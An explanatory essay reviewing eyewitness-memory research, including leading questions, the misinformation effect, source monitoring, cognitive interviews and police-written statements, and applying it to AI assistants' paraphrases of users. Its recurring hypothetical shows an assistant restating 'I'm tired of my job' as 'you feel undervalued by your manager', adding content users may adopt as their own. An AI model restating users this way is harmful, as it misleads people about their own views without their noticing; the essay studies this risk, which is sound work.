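# Can an AI's Paraphrase or Summary of What You Said Change What You Believe?

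## What does it mean for a restatement to act as a leading question?

Restating someone means paraphrasing or summarising back to them what they said or meant. Therapists, journalists and police interviewers do this in their work, and so do AI chat assistants. Suppose a user types "I'm tired of my job", the assistant replies "so you feel undervalued by your manager", and the user says "yes".

The reply keeps the user's unhappiness at work but drops the tiredness. It also drops the reference to the job as a whole, which might have meant the hours, the commute or years of repetitive work. It adds a feeling of being undervalued and a manager who is to blame for it. The user mentioned neither, and neither follows from being tired of a job. Both are added content, which is anything in a restatement that the person did not say and that does not follow from what they said.

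The "yes" is hard to interpret. The reply may have expressed something the user felt but had not managed to put into words. The user may have agreed out of politeness or to move on. Or the reply may have created a new grievance, which the user may later remember as their own. Psychologists have studied that last possibility for half a century, mostly with witnesses to accidents and crimes. It matters more with AI because language models constantly restate what users say, in prose fluent enough to pass for what the user would have written with more time. One model also talks to an enormous number of people, so a slant that would affect only a few clients if a single therapist had it can show up in the stated views of a whole population.

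### What a restatement takes for granted

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of real talk, call a restatement a "formulation". *Formulation* (Kurhila and Radice, 2023) distinguishes formulations of gist, which summarise what the other person said, from formulations of upshot, which draw out an implication. The distinction goes back to a 1979 paper by Heritage and Watson. According to *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* (Roca-Cuberes, 2014), they also held that every formulation preserves, deletes and transforms parts of the original. Every summary therefore has to drop and reword things, and doing so is not a fault in itself. The problem with the job reply is that it is worded as a gist but its content is an upshot, and a doubtful one.

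*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) defines a leading question as one whose wording or substance points the witness towards the answer the questioner wants. The term also covers a question that takes an unestablished fact, called a presupposition, for granted. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes a presupposition as a condition that must hold for the question to be appropriate in its context. For example, asking a witness for the speed of a car as it ran a stop sign presupposes that the sign existed.

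Presuppositions are unusually hard to dislodge. They typically remain when a sentence is turned into a question or a denial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains. "Was it your manager who wore you down?" and "It wasn't your manager who wore you down" both presuppose that somebody did. Hearers often adjust what they take to be true so that the sentence makes sense, which philosophers call accommodation.

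By that strict test, "so you feel undervalued by your manager" presupposes very little. Its negation still implies that you have a manager, but not that you feel undervalued. The act of restating carries a stronger presupposition. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that we should study what speakers presuppose rather than what sentences presuppose. Anyone who restates what another person said presupposes that the content is already common ground, because the other person has just said it. "Do you feel undervalued by your manager?" leaves the matter open, so "no" is an ordinary answer, but answering "no" to the restatement tells the speaker that they got you wrong.

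Disagreeing with a restatement is awkward. Heritage and Watson found that conversation is organised to favour confirming a formulation, which is a restatement of what someone has said. Roca-Cuberes reports their reason, that a plain "no" casts doubt on whether the other person was listening or understood. *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) shows this pattern in recorded sessions. When a therapist asks one client what started his hallucinations, he says he doesn't know why it happens. A few turns later, the therapist asks whether he is saying that it was the argument with his dad, and he agrees that he would think so. The client had mentioned the argument earlier, but the therapist put the causal claim into words and presented it as what the client was saying.

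People can reject a restatement. In a political interview that Antaki and colleagues reprint, the interviewer suggests that the respondent might use the law against unions again. The respondent replies, "Not necessarily against unions", and gives a lengthy correction. A practised interviewee may find this easier than most people do. Roberts and Lamb (1999), in *Children's responses when interviewers distort details during investigative interviews*, found 140 places in 68 abuse interviews where the interviewer had distorted what the child said. The children corrected a third of them. Hunt and Borgida (2001), in *Is That What I Said?*, had an interviewer contradict details that children and adults had given about a video. Adults objected more than children did, but the most common response overall was to ignore the change, which does not show that people agreed to it.

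It is unclear how much of this applies when an AI does the restating. A user might not be embarrassed to tell software that it has misread them. But a restatement also encourages agreement by presenting its words as the user's own view, and this effect does not depend on politeness.

### What Loftus found

In their first experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and then answered questions about it. One question was how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, with a different verb for each group of nine students.

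| Verb in the question | Mean speed estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

Four of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds. The mean estimates were 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph, 36.2 for the one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40. Doubling the real speed therefore barely changed the estimates, even though they shifted by up to 9 mph when a verb in the question changed.

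The verb might only have biased the answer, so that a student torn between 30 and 40 said 40 after hearing "smashed", or it might have changed what the student remembered. The second experiment tried to determine which. Another 150 students saw a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty were asked the speed question with "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes (32%), compared with seven of the "hit" group (14%) and six of the control group (12%). The difference between the verbs shrank but remained when Loftus and Palmer compared students who had given similar speed estimates, so the verb seems to have had an effect beyond raising the estimate.

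This resembles a restatement because the students had already described the accident in their own words, and the experimenters then described it back to them using a stronger word. Nobody had mentioned glass, so the students who reported it supplied it themselves, presumably because smashes tend to involve glass. Similarly, a user in the job example who accepts "undervalued" may go on to recall slights that no one suggested.

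The speed result has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people online and found no overall effect of the verb, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They list failed replications going back to 1978, including Raghunath, Fultz and Sanchez (2021), *Car Crash Speed Estimates Not Biased by Leading Questions*. FORRT's atlas entry for the study, *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, lists only one replication, a 2017 experiment on collisions in sport, which also failed. Zwaan reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that another attempt is in preparation. Holmes and colleagues did not test the broken-glass question a week later, so their work doesn't change the evidence for that result, which is sixteen people against seven and thin for such a famous finding.

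Holmes and colleagues found that people who wrote shorter descriptions of the accident were more likely to show the expected verb effect. The analysis was exploratory, though the pattern appeared in both of their experiments. If it is real, someone who has typed five words about their job may be easier to lead than someone who has typed a page.

Loftus's 1975 experiments bear more directly on the question because they compare asking about a thing with assuming it exists. In one, 150 students watched a video of a car accident that showed no barn. Half then answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", and the other half answered a question that didn't mention a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

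Hearing the word "barn" might be enough to explain that result, so another experiment separated mention from presupposition. One group answered direct questions about things absent from a film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that assumed the same things were there, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group got neither. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The rate of false "yes" answers was 15.6% in the direct-question group, 29.2% in the false-presupposition group and 8.4% in the control group. The difference between the direct-question and control groups was not statistically significant, so mention alone may have had no effect. Loftus describes presupposition as a way of "introducing information without calling attention to it".

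True presuppositions also had an effect. When a film did contain a stop sign, 53% of students reported it after a question that presupposed it, compared with 35% after a question that didn't. An accurate restatement might similarly help someone remember what they meant.

Most of this evidence concerns films, but users mostly talk about their own lives. Loftus reports a small unpublished study in which she asked 40 people about their headaches. People asked whether they got headaches "frequently" reported an average of 2.2 a week, compared with 0.7 for people asked whether they got them "occasionally". The wording changed their immediate answers about personal experience, but the study did not test their memory later.

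The broader misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event changes what people report about it, is better supported than the verb study's finding. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, reproduced it online in 2026 and judged it robust, though partly caused by participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. None of these experiments tested a restatement in the strict sense, which would present the false detail to people as something they had said themselves.

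### Acceptance, adoption and misattribution

The user's "yes" in the job example shows that they accept the restatement when they see it, but it is weak evidence that they believe it. Wright, Memon and colleagues review research in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* on why witnesses repeat other people's mistakes, and one reason is to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. In a line-up study they describe, people who probably knew the right answer went along with an actor's wrong one more often when they thought the results were only pilot data than when they thought police and courts would use them. A casual chat with an assistant is closer to the pilot condition, where less seemed to depend on the answer.

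Adoption takes longer to show. Suppose that a week later a friend asks the user why work is going badly, without mentioning the manager, and the user says, "my manager doesn't value me". The user is now stating the added content as their own view, with no assistant there to agree with. The experiments that tested people a week after the film checked for adoption in this way.

Suppose the friend then asks where that idea came from. The user might say, "I've felt it for months, I told the assistant about it", when the assistant was the first to mention the manager. This is misattribution, because the user claims the added content as their own when it came from the assistant. If the user instead says, "the assistant put it that way and I thought it was right", they have adopted the idea without misattribution, which is how people ordinarily learn things from each other.

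People can repeat a detail they heard from someone else without believing they saw it themselves. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discussed an event with a fellow witness, wrote individual accounts, and then circled whatever they remembered only from the other person. Participants recognized that about half of the errors they had picked up came from the fellow witness, but believed they had seen the rest themselves. The written accounts alone would not have shown which errors people believed they had seen.

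A reported feeling is harder to verify than a reported barn, because there is no film to check it against. The user may really have felt undervalued all along.

### How this differs from persuasion

An assistant could have replied, "I think your manager may be undervaluing you." That is open persuasion, or at least an open suggestion. The user knows the claim is the assistant's, so they can ask what it is based on, consider whether a chat assistant could know, and reject it without implying that the assistant misheard them.

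The restated version presents the same claim without those prompts to scrutinise it. The user seems to have no reason to ask for evidence, because the claim appears to be a report of what they just said, and they are the authority on that. Loftus, quoted by Wright and colleagues, compared misleading information to a Trojan horse that gets in "precisely because we do not detect its influence". A poor paraphrase of "tired" can mislead the user in this way even without any intention to influence them.

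Whether a restatement acts as a leading question or an ordinary suggestion depends on whether the user notices what the AI added. Someone who reads "undervalued by your manager" and thinks "I never mentioned my manager" has noticed the addition and can treat it like any other suggestion.

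## How does suggested content get into a person's memory?

If a user doesn't notice that an assistant has added a manager to their complaint about work, that detail may or may not enter the user's memory. Psychologists study the effect of such suggestions mainly with a three-stage experiment. People first witness an event, usually on film or in slides. They then read an account or answer questions containing false details about the event. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event. A control group does the same without the false details. The misinformation effect is the difference between the two groups' test results.

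*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pooled 480 such studies with about 59,000 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by about 0.7 standard deviations, a substantial effect. But the results varied so much that the review suggests treating the effect as several related phenomena. The average is therefore a poor guide to a particular case such as a restatement, so it helps to know how the effect arises.

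### Does the false detail replace the true one?

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students thirty slides of an accident in which a red Datsun knocked down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the others saw it at a yield sign. All the students then answered twenty questions, one of which asked whether another car passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign (or, in the other version, the yield sign). For about half the students, it named the wrong sign. Twenty minutes later, the students saw pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen before. When the question had named the right sign, 75% picked the right slide. When it had named the wrong one, 41% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

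Loftus and colleagues concluded that the question had changed the students' memory, either by replacing the old sign with the new one or by forming a competing memory so strong that the old one was effectively gone. Both explanations assume that the students had taken in the original sign, and further experiments in the same paper indicated that most had.

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, argued that people could get the same scores without any damage to their memory. Some people never noticed the sign or have forgotten it, so they answer from the questionnaire. Others remember both signs but choose the one in the questionnaire because they assume the experimenter got it right.

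A hypothetical example shows how a misled group could score much lower than a control group without anyone losing a memory. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people in each group remember the true sign. In the control group, the other 60 guess and half are right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, suppose that 40 of the other 60 choose the false sign they read about and 20 guess. Half of those guesses are right, so the group scores 50%. If ten of the people who remember the true sign also defer to the questionnaire, the score drops to 40%, thirty points below the control group.

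McCloskey and Zaragoza tested their argument by removing the misleading detail from the choices. If people had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver, for example, they chose between a hammer and a wrench. Gap-filling and deferring can't lower the misled group's score on this modified test, so both groups in the invented example would score 70%. If the misinformation had erased the original memory, the misled group should still do worse, but McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups.

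That result makes it unlikely that misinformation completely overwrites the original memory, but it may still do some damage. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a small but reliable effect even on the modified test. It also cites a 1983 experiment by Bekerian and Bowers in which the effect disappeared when the test recreated the context in which people had first seen the event, so the original memory had been blocked rather than erased.

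Wiechert and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in a 2026 replication that used an accident video made in the game Grand Theft Auto. To reduce the incentive to please the researchers, they offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points on their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear. They then showed people the misleading information before the accident instead of after it. If people report a false detail only because it is more active in memory than the true one, the misleading information should affect their answers in either order. It had no effect when it came first, which suggests that later information blocks or overwrites earlier information, although they warn that the change of order might itself explain the result. A restatement of someone's experience always comes after the experience, as the misleading information did when it affected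 people's answers.

### How do people judge where a memory came from?

In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue instead that people usually infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, rather than retrieving the origin directly. A memory with a lot of visual detail and a clear setting probably comes from something they saw, while one that includes a record of their own reasoning is probably an idea they had themselves. These judgements are mostly quick and accurate, but they fail when memories from two sources are alike. A student could remember both signs well and be wrong only about which one was in the slides.

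Lindsay (1990), in *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details*, tested whether people report suggested details because they confuse them with what they saw or because they defer to the source. Before the test, Lindsay told people that none of the right answers appeared in the story they had read, so anyone who remembered reading a detail there had a reason not to give it. People still reported details from the story as things they had seen in the slides when the conditions made the two hard to tell apart, but they mostly avoided this mistake when the two were easy to tell apart.

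The misinformation effect also depends on how people are questioned. Blank and Launay cite a 1989 study by Lindsay and Johnson that found no effect when people had to say where each item came from.

Misattribution, in which someone mistakes added content for their own, is a failure of source monitoring. Restatements seem likely to cause it, because they reuse some of the user's words and concern the user's own life. A user who reads "undervalued by your manager" may also consider whether it is true and think of an example. The memory then includes their own reasoning, which is one of the signs people use to recognise their own ideas. This follows from the theory, but the witness experiments do not test it directly.

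### Why do some people yield when they know the sources disagree?

In 1978, Loftus and colleagues tested whether people who gave the suggested answer were knowingly deferring to the questionnaire. After the memory test, they explained the purpose of the study to 90 students and asked which sign each had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Seventeen of the misled students had picked the wrong slide, and only two of them (12%) now named both signs correctly. Few of the seventeen therefore seem to have deferred knowingly, although the group is small and people may not like to take back an answer they have just given.

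Later research also found that people sometimes repeat misinformation even when they remember the original. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2021) describes a study in which participants took the usual memory test, heard a full explanation of the experiment and then reported what each source had said. Many of those who had answered with the misinformation could report both versions correctly. In another study, some participants gave the false answers even though they could consult both sources while answering, which neither forgetting nor source confusion can explain.

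Szpitalak and Polczyk's explanation is that these people don't trust their own memory. In the first of their three experiments, 213 school students heard a recording about planned university reforms and later read a summary of it. The misled group's summary had ten details altered or added. Some of the students also wrote down their greatest achievements in life and received positive feedback on their memory. Among the misled students, those who received this treatment gave fewer of the false answers than those who didn't, and the improvement came through confidence in their memory, not general self-confidence.

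A user might defer to an assistant in the same way, especially if they are unsure how they feel and the assistant sounds confident. They would accept the restatement knowing that it differs from what they said, and might never adopt the added content.

### Noticing the discrepancy

Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy Detection and Vulnerability to Misleading Postevent Information*, proposed that misinformation is more likely to change what people recall when they do not immediately notice that it conflicts with their memory. They found that people who read the misleading account slowly were harder to mislead. Users who skim an assistant's summary might be easier to mislead for the same reason.

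Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The history of an idea* that people also find it harder to notice a conflict as the original memory fades. In another of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, the misleading question did more harm when students answered it just before a delayed test than straight after the slides. However, the paper also describes a study in which people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives accepted misinformation as often as everyone else.

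A user can compare a restatement with the message they just typed, which is probably still on the screen, or with the experience they were describing, which may be months old. Comparing it with the message should be easy, but "undervalued by your manager" doesn't contradict "I'm tired of my job", so the user has to notice the addition without a contradiction to alert them. To know whether the addition is true, they have to recall the experience.

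Loftus reported in 1979 that people who were exposed to a blatantly false detail rejected it and also resisted subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, tried to replicate this in two large experiments and found neither result. Someone who notices a glaring error by an AI assistant may therefore be no better at spotting its smaller ones.

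### Repetition

An assistant that adds a manager to its first summary may mention the manager again in later replies. In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence*, O’Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of repetition matters, and whether the number of people repeating the detail does. In their first experiment, 267 students watched a robbery on video and then read three interview transcripts. Each false detail appeared either once or three times, and the transcripts came from either one witness or three. Repetition made the students more suggestible, but the number of witnesses made no difference, even in a second experiment where the witnesses appeared on video and were easy to tell apart. Two meta-analyses in the same paper gave the same results, although the one on the number of witnesses drew only on these experiments and one earlier study.

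O'Donnell and colleagues think people respond to how easily a detail comes to mind and pay little attention to who supplied it. If so, one assistant repeating its own paraphrase could have much the same effect as several people agreeing. The format may also matter. A 1996 study by Mitchell and Zaragoza found that people made more errors when they encountered the same false detail in print, on audio and on video than when they encountered it three times in one format.

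Repeated suggestion can also affect what people remember about their own lives. In the "lost in the mall" study, researchers told participants that, according to a relative, they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. Over a few interviews, about a quarter came to remember all or part of this invented event. Loftus and colleagues' 2025 review cites an analysis of eight similar studies, in which around 30% of participants formed false memories. Critics argue that many of these reports may contain fragments of real memories. The method also puts more pressure on people than a passing paraphrase does, because it relies on a relative's authority and on repeated attempts to remember.

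### Does telling the story first protect people?

A person has just told their story when it is restated, but the standard experiment leaves out this step. Many studies have found that people who answer questions about an event before they meet misinformation accept more of it, even though recalling an event usually strengthens memory for it. Researchers call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

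LaPaglia and Chan (2019), in *Telling a good story*, tried to explain why recalling an event before encountering misinformation only sometimes makes people more suggestible. In a 2013 study, they had found that recall increased suggestibility when the misinformation came in a narrative and reduced it when the misinformation came in questions. But the narrative had retold the whole event, while the questions had stood alone, so the surrounding story might have mattered more than the question format.

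In three new experiments, each with 120 students, the students watched a 25-minute television episode about a bank robbery. Half of them then answered fourteen open questions about it, such as how many warning shots the robber fired, and got no feedback. The other half played Tetris. After a twenty-minute unrelated video, all the students encountered false versions of seven of the fourteen details. For example, they might read that the robber fired two warning shots, when he had fired three. About 25 minutes later, they took a final test, with instructions to rely only on their memory of the episode.

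In the first experiment, students read either a full retelling of the episode or only the passages that contained the tested details. In the second, LaPaglia and Chan put the false details into questions, which either stood alone or came between passages of the retelling. In the third, everyone read the full retelling, but for some students they shuffled the passages surrounding the tested details. The table shows the share of misleading details that students later gave as answers.

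| How the false details were presented | Recalled the episode first | Did not recall it first |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 53% | 36% |
| Narrative without the surrounding story | 36% | 37% |
| Questions within the surrounding story | 36% | 24% |
| Questions alone | 19% | 32% |
| Full narrative in order | 40% | 23% |
| Full narrative with the surrounding story shuffled | 30% | 27% |

Prior recall made students more suggestible whenever the false details came inside a coherent retelling, even if they were phrased as questions. It protected students only when the questions stood alone. That protective effect was borderline statistically significant, though it matches the 2013 study. The harmful effect also appeared in answers that students felt sure of. Among those answers in the first experiment, the full narrative produced misinformation 56% of the time after prior recall and 38% without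 it.

LaPaglia and Chan suggest that answering questions about a detail draws attention to it, so people learn the later, false version better. When that version comes in a smooth story, they tend to follow the general meaning and absorb the detail along with the rest. A bare question makes them think about the exact detail, and someone who has just recalled it is well placed to spot the mistake. Recalling the detail correctly beforehand gave only partial protection. With the full narrative, students later gave the false version of 43% of the details they had first recalled correctly, compared with 68% of those they had got wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the details they got right were easier.

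Nobody in these experiments heard their own account restated, so applying the results to restatements is an inference. A user who tells a long story and gets back an orderly summary with one wrong detail is much like the students who recalled the episode and then read the full narrative. If the comparison holds, having just told the story should make the user more likely to remember the wrong detail as part of what happened. Language models are good at putting rambling accounts in order, which might add to the risk. A short question such as "Was it your manager?" should be safer, and having just told the story should help the user answer it correctly.

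This prediction may be wrong. The students waited twenty minutes, while an assistant replies within seconds, and a user can scroll up to check their own words. The students also answered set questions instead of telling a story their own way, although LaPaglia and Chan think the form of the first recall is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* found that the direction of the effect depends on the delay before the final test. The fifty-year review found no significant effect of testing overall. Opposite effects in different studies could have cancelled out, but the review doesn't support a general rule that telling a story first makes people easier to mislead.

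### Do warnings help afterwards?

Blank and Launay's meta-analysis covered 25 papers in which researchers exposed people to misinformation, then warned them about it immediately before a memory test. The meta-analysis used odds ratios to measure the misinformation's effect, with 1 meaning no effect. For reporting the false detail, the ratio was 4.84 without a warning and 2.10 with one. For failing to remember the original detail, it was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. In both cases, the ratio with a warning was 43% of the ratio without one.

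Without a warning, misled participants gave the false detail 42.3% of the time, compared with 17.7% for controls. With a warning, the figures were 28.5% and 19.5%, so the gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 9.

Warnings also helped misled people remember the original details, raising their accuracy from 51.5% to 63.3%. Controls' accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, but this could have been chance. Misled people's improvement is further evidence against overwriting, because a warning just before the test can't restore a memory that no longer exists. On tests with two answer choices, people might improve simply by avoiding the one the warning discredited. But about 40% of the estimates for original details came from recall tests, where people had to produce the answer themselves, and the effect that remained after a warning was similar on those tests.

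The most effective warnings explained how and why the researchers had planted the false details. No significant misinformation effect remained after these warnings, but only three studies used them. Vaguer warnings that some details might be wrong were not significantly less effective than more specific ones, which is encouraging because outside the laboratory nobody usually knows which details are false. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* used a vague warning, telling participants that people's reports sometimes contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory. This warning reduced acceptance of false details on a recognition test.

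Repetition may make warnings less useful. Loftus and colleagues' 2025 review describes a 2003 study in which warnings worked when people had seen the misinformation once but failed when they had seen it more than once. But a 2022 study found that warnings could help in both cases. The warnings in Blank and Launay's analysis came just before people had to remember, which is the best possible time. A user who talks to an assistant about their job and then describes it to a friend a week later will probably get no such warning.

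## How do human interviewers restate an account, and what goes wrong?

Police interviewers have to help people remember without supplying the memory. They can rarely count on a warning to undo a false detail later, so their training concentrates on keeping such details out of the interview. The best-known method is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman devised in the 1980s. (Survey researchers use the same name for an unrelated way of testing questionnaires.)

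### The cognitive interview, step by step

*Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* (1985) gives the four instructions to the witness that the original method relied on. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally recreate the circumstances, including what they could see and hear and how they felt, because this helps people remember more. The interviewer also asks them to report everything, even details that seem trivial. Another instruction is to recount the events in a different order, such as from the end backwards, which makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens. The witness is also told to describe the scene from another point of view, such as from where a cashier was standing.

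These instructions contain no information about the event, so they can't plant any, although imagining the cashier's view may encourage some guessing.

Fisher and Geiselman soon found that how the interviewer talked with the witness mattered as well as the witness's memory. In 1992 they published an enhanced version of the cognitive interview, which *Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) describes. The interviewer builds rapport and then hands control to the witness, explaining that the witness should do most of the talking because they know what happened and the interviewer doesn't. The interviewer doesn't interrupt, asks mainly open questions, and fits each question to what the witness is thinking about at that moment. The witness may close their eyes to concentrate, or sketch things that are hard to describe. The interviewer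 also tells them not to guess.

The UK government's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023) sets out four phases for interviews with victims and witnesses. The interviewer first builds rapport and explains the ground rules, including that the witness should speak up if the interviewer misunderstands them or summarises them wrongly. The witness then gives a free account, with only neutral prompts such as "did anything else happen?" Next, the interviewer divides the account into topics and asks about each, starting with open questions and moving to narrower ones if necessary. Either/or and leading questions are a last resort. In the closing phase, the interviewer may go back over the account.

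Interviewers should use the witness's own words as far as possible throughout the interview. During the free account, their prompts should leave out any disputable fact the witness hasn't yet mentioned. They should almost never be the first to suggest that a particular person committed the offence, because it would then be very hard to show that the idea came from the witness. The College of Policing's *Witnesses’ own words and open questioning* gives a similar reason for preferring open questions, which make an officer less likely to influence the account by accident. An interviewer following these rules would respond to "I'm tired of my job" with something like "You said you're tired of your job. Tell me about that," and would mention a manager only if the speaker had already done so.

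### How much more do people remember, and how much of it is wrong?

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a meta-analysis of 25 years of research, found that the cognitive interview produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. People were no more likely to invent details. The results replicated an earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, in which the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect ones by 0.28. About 85% of the details people gave were correct, compared with 82% in standard interviews.

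People who say more can make more errors even if their accuracy doesn't fall. Someone who gives 50 details at 82% accuracy gets nine wrong, while someone who gives 80 details at 85% accuracy gets twelve wrong. For a detective who needs leads, the extra 27 correct details are probably worth three more mistakes. It also matters whether a mistake came from the witness or the interviewer. A witness who misremembers a coat in a way the interviewer didn't suggest has made an ordinary memory error.

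Fisher and colleagues also describe tests in real investigations. In Miami, robbery detectives trained in the cognitive interview got 50% to 60% more information from witnesses than untrained colleagues did, or than they had before training. About 94% of that information matched other witnesses' reports. In Israel, security officers interviewed 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks twice, using their standard method the first time. The second time, people given a cognitive interview added an average of 42 new details, compared with 12 for those given the standard interview again.

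An English study of 28 police officers had less consistent results. Officers who trained in the cognitive interview switched from closed to open questions and collected more details. Another group that learned the cognitive interview together with a second method did neither, which is odd if the cognitive training caused the changes. Each of the four groups had only about seven officers, so chance could explain a lot. Fisher, who took part in the Miami and Israeli studies, also co-invented the cognitive interview.

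All these trials compared whole interviews, so they don't isolate the effect of sticking to the witness's words, which is the rule that matters most for restatements. They do support the method as a way to help people remember more.

### Getting the account before anyone restates it

After a large incident, the police may take weeks to interview every witness. The self-administered interview is a booklet that witnesses fill in by themselves at the scene or soon afterwards, so no interviewer paraphrases their answers. As described in *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), the booklet first asks for a full account, with instructions to reconstruct the circumstances, report everything and avoid guessing. It then asks about the perpetrator's appearance, has the witness sketch the scene, and prompts for other people present, vehicles and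 anything left out.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 19 studies. People who used the booklet gave many more correct details than people who gave an account in another way, usually free recall (a difference of 0.99 standard deviations). They also gave many more incorrect details (0.75), and their accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Horry and colleagues suggest that people using the booklet relax their standards for what is worth reporting. In the three comparisons with another structured questionnaire, the booklet's advantage in correct details was small and not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come from detailed prompting in general.

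The booklet is useful mainly because it improves later interviews. When questioned again, people who had completed it gave more correct details than people who hadn't (a difference of 0.56 standard deviations), and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher.

It is less clear whether answering the booklet's questions protects people from misinformation. Gomes and colleagues showed 93 students a film of two men moving a corpse. A third of the students then typed their answers, a third spoke them, and a third gave no account. Four days later, everyone read a news report that got eight details wrong. After another three days, the students who had typed an account recalled 67 correct details on average, and those who had spoken one recalled 70, compared with 51 for the rest. Both groups also repeated fewer of the news report's errors, about 0.6 on average compared with 0.9, but the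 difference was not statistically significant. Since students rarely repeated the errors, the experiment had little chance of detecting protection in free recall. The false details misled students more on a recognition test, but that test showed no protection either. An earlier study by the booklet's developers did find some protection.

Students in the experiment also repeated 55% of the mistakes they had made in their first account. An early account therefore preserves a person's errors along with their accurate memories, but it also records what they said before anyone else reworded it.

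### Reading the account back

At the end of an interview, the interviewer can summarise the account and ask the witness to correct it. This is the part of the interview most like an AI assistant's "so what you mean is...". The witness can catch misunderstandings while both people still remember the conversation, and hearing the account again can remind the witness of something they left out.

Under the UK government's rules for this review, interviewers should summarise only if it is necessary and appropriate, and not when the witness is tired, upset or distracted, because the witness may not be able to listen properly. They should keep to the witness's words and explicitly ask the witness to correct anything missing or wrong. They should also say that new information is welcome, since people are otherwise unlikely to interrupt. Earlier in the interview, they may summarise at the end of a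 topic if what the witness said was disjointed or ambiguous, but they shouldn't do so routinely.

The review is both useful and risky because the witness hears someone else's version of their account. If the interviewer makes a mistake and the witness misses it, the witness has heard the error as part of their own story. LaPaglia and Chan's results suggest that having just told the story could make the witness more likely to remember the error as part of what happened, but the pair did not test a review of this kind, so the size of the risk is unknown.

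The risk is probably highest when an account is disjointed or ambiguous. Interviewers have good reason to summarise such an account, because they may well have misunderstood it. But to make it coherent, they have to choose an order and an interpretation, and a witness who was already unsure will find it hard to object to those choices.

The UK government warns that witnesses, particularly vulnerable ones, may say what they think an authority figure wants to hear, and that "do you understand?" may get an automatic yes. It recommends asking the witness to explain in their own words what the interviewer has just said. Similarly, after summarizing an account, an interviewer could ask the witness which parts they would put differently, which takes more thought to answer than "is that right?"

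### When the restatement becomes the evidence

In many countries, an officer writes up the interview as a first-person statement and the witness signs it, so the officer's wording appears as the witness's own. Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022), in *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, compared 15 signed statements from England and Wales with transcripts of the recorded interviews. Ten cases involved theft, three criminal damage, one an assault and one a public order incident.

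The researchers checked every detail in the transcript against the statement and every detail in the statement against the transcript. The table adds up their counts for all 15 cases.

| What happened to the detail | Number | Share of all details |
|---|---|---|
| The statement matched the interview | 2,365 | 66% |
| The officer left it out | 520 | 15% |
| The officer added it | 252 | 7% |
| The officer already knew it (such as the witness's address) | 216 | 6% |
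| The officer distorted it | 209 | 6% |
| The officer wrote the opposite | 10 | 0.3% |

All 15 statements contained errors, and 13 included information that the witness never gave in the interview. The share of details reproduced accurately ranged from 19% to 87%, and the least accurate statement left out more than half of the details. One statement accounted for 105 of the 252 additions, so the overall rate of added content depends heavily on it. In the other 14, distortions were more common than additions.

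Some of the changes could matter in court. One witness spoke of a "few of the lads", and the officer wrote "gang of youths". Another said that one of the group was carrying a television, and the officer wrote "they were carrying TV". A witness who couldn't hear what people were saying signed a statement with a sentence beginning "I recall the conversation". One officer left out the remark "I didn't actually see any damage". Officers also added details, including brown hair and a claim that nothing had blocked the witness's view.

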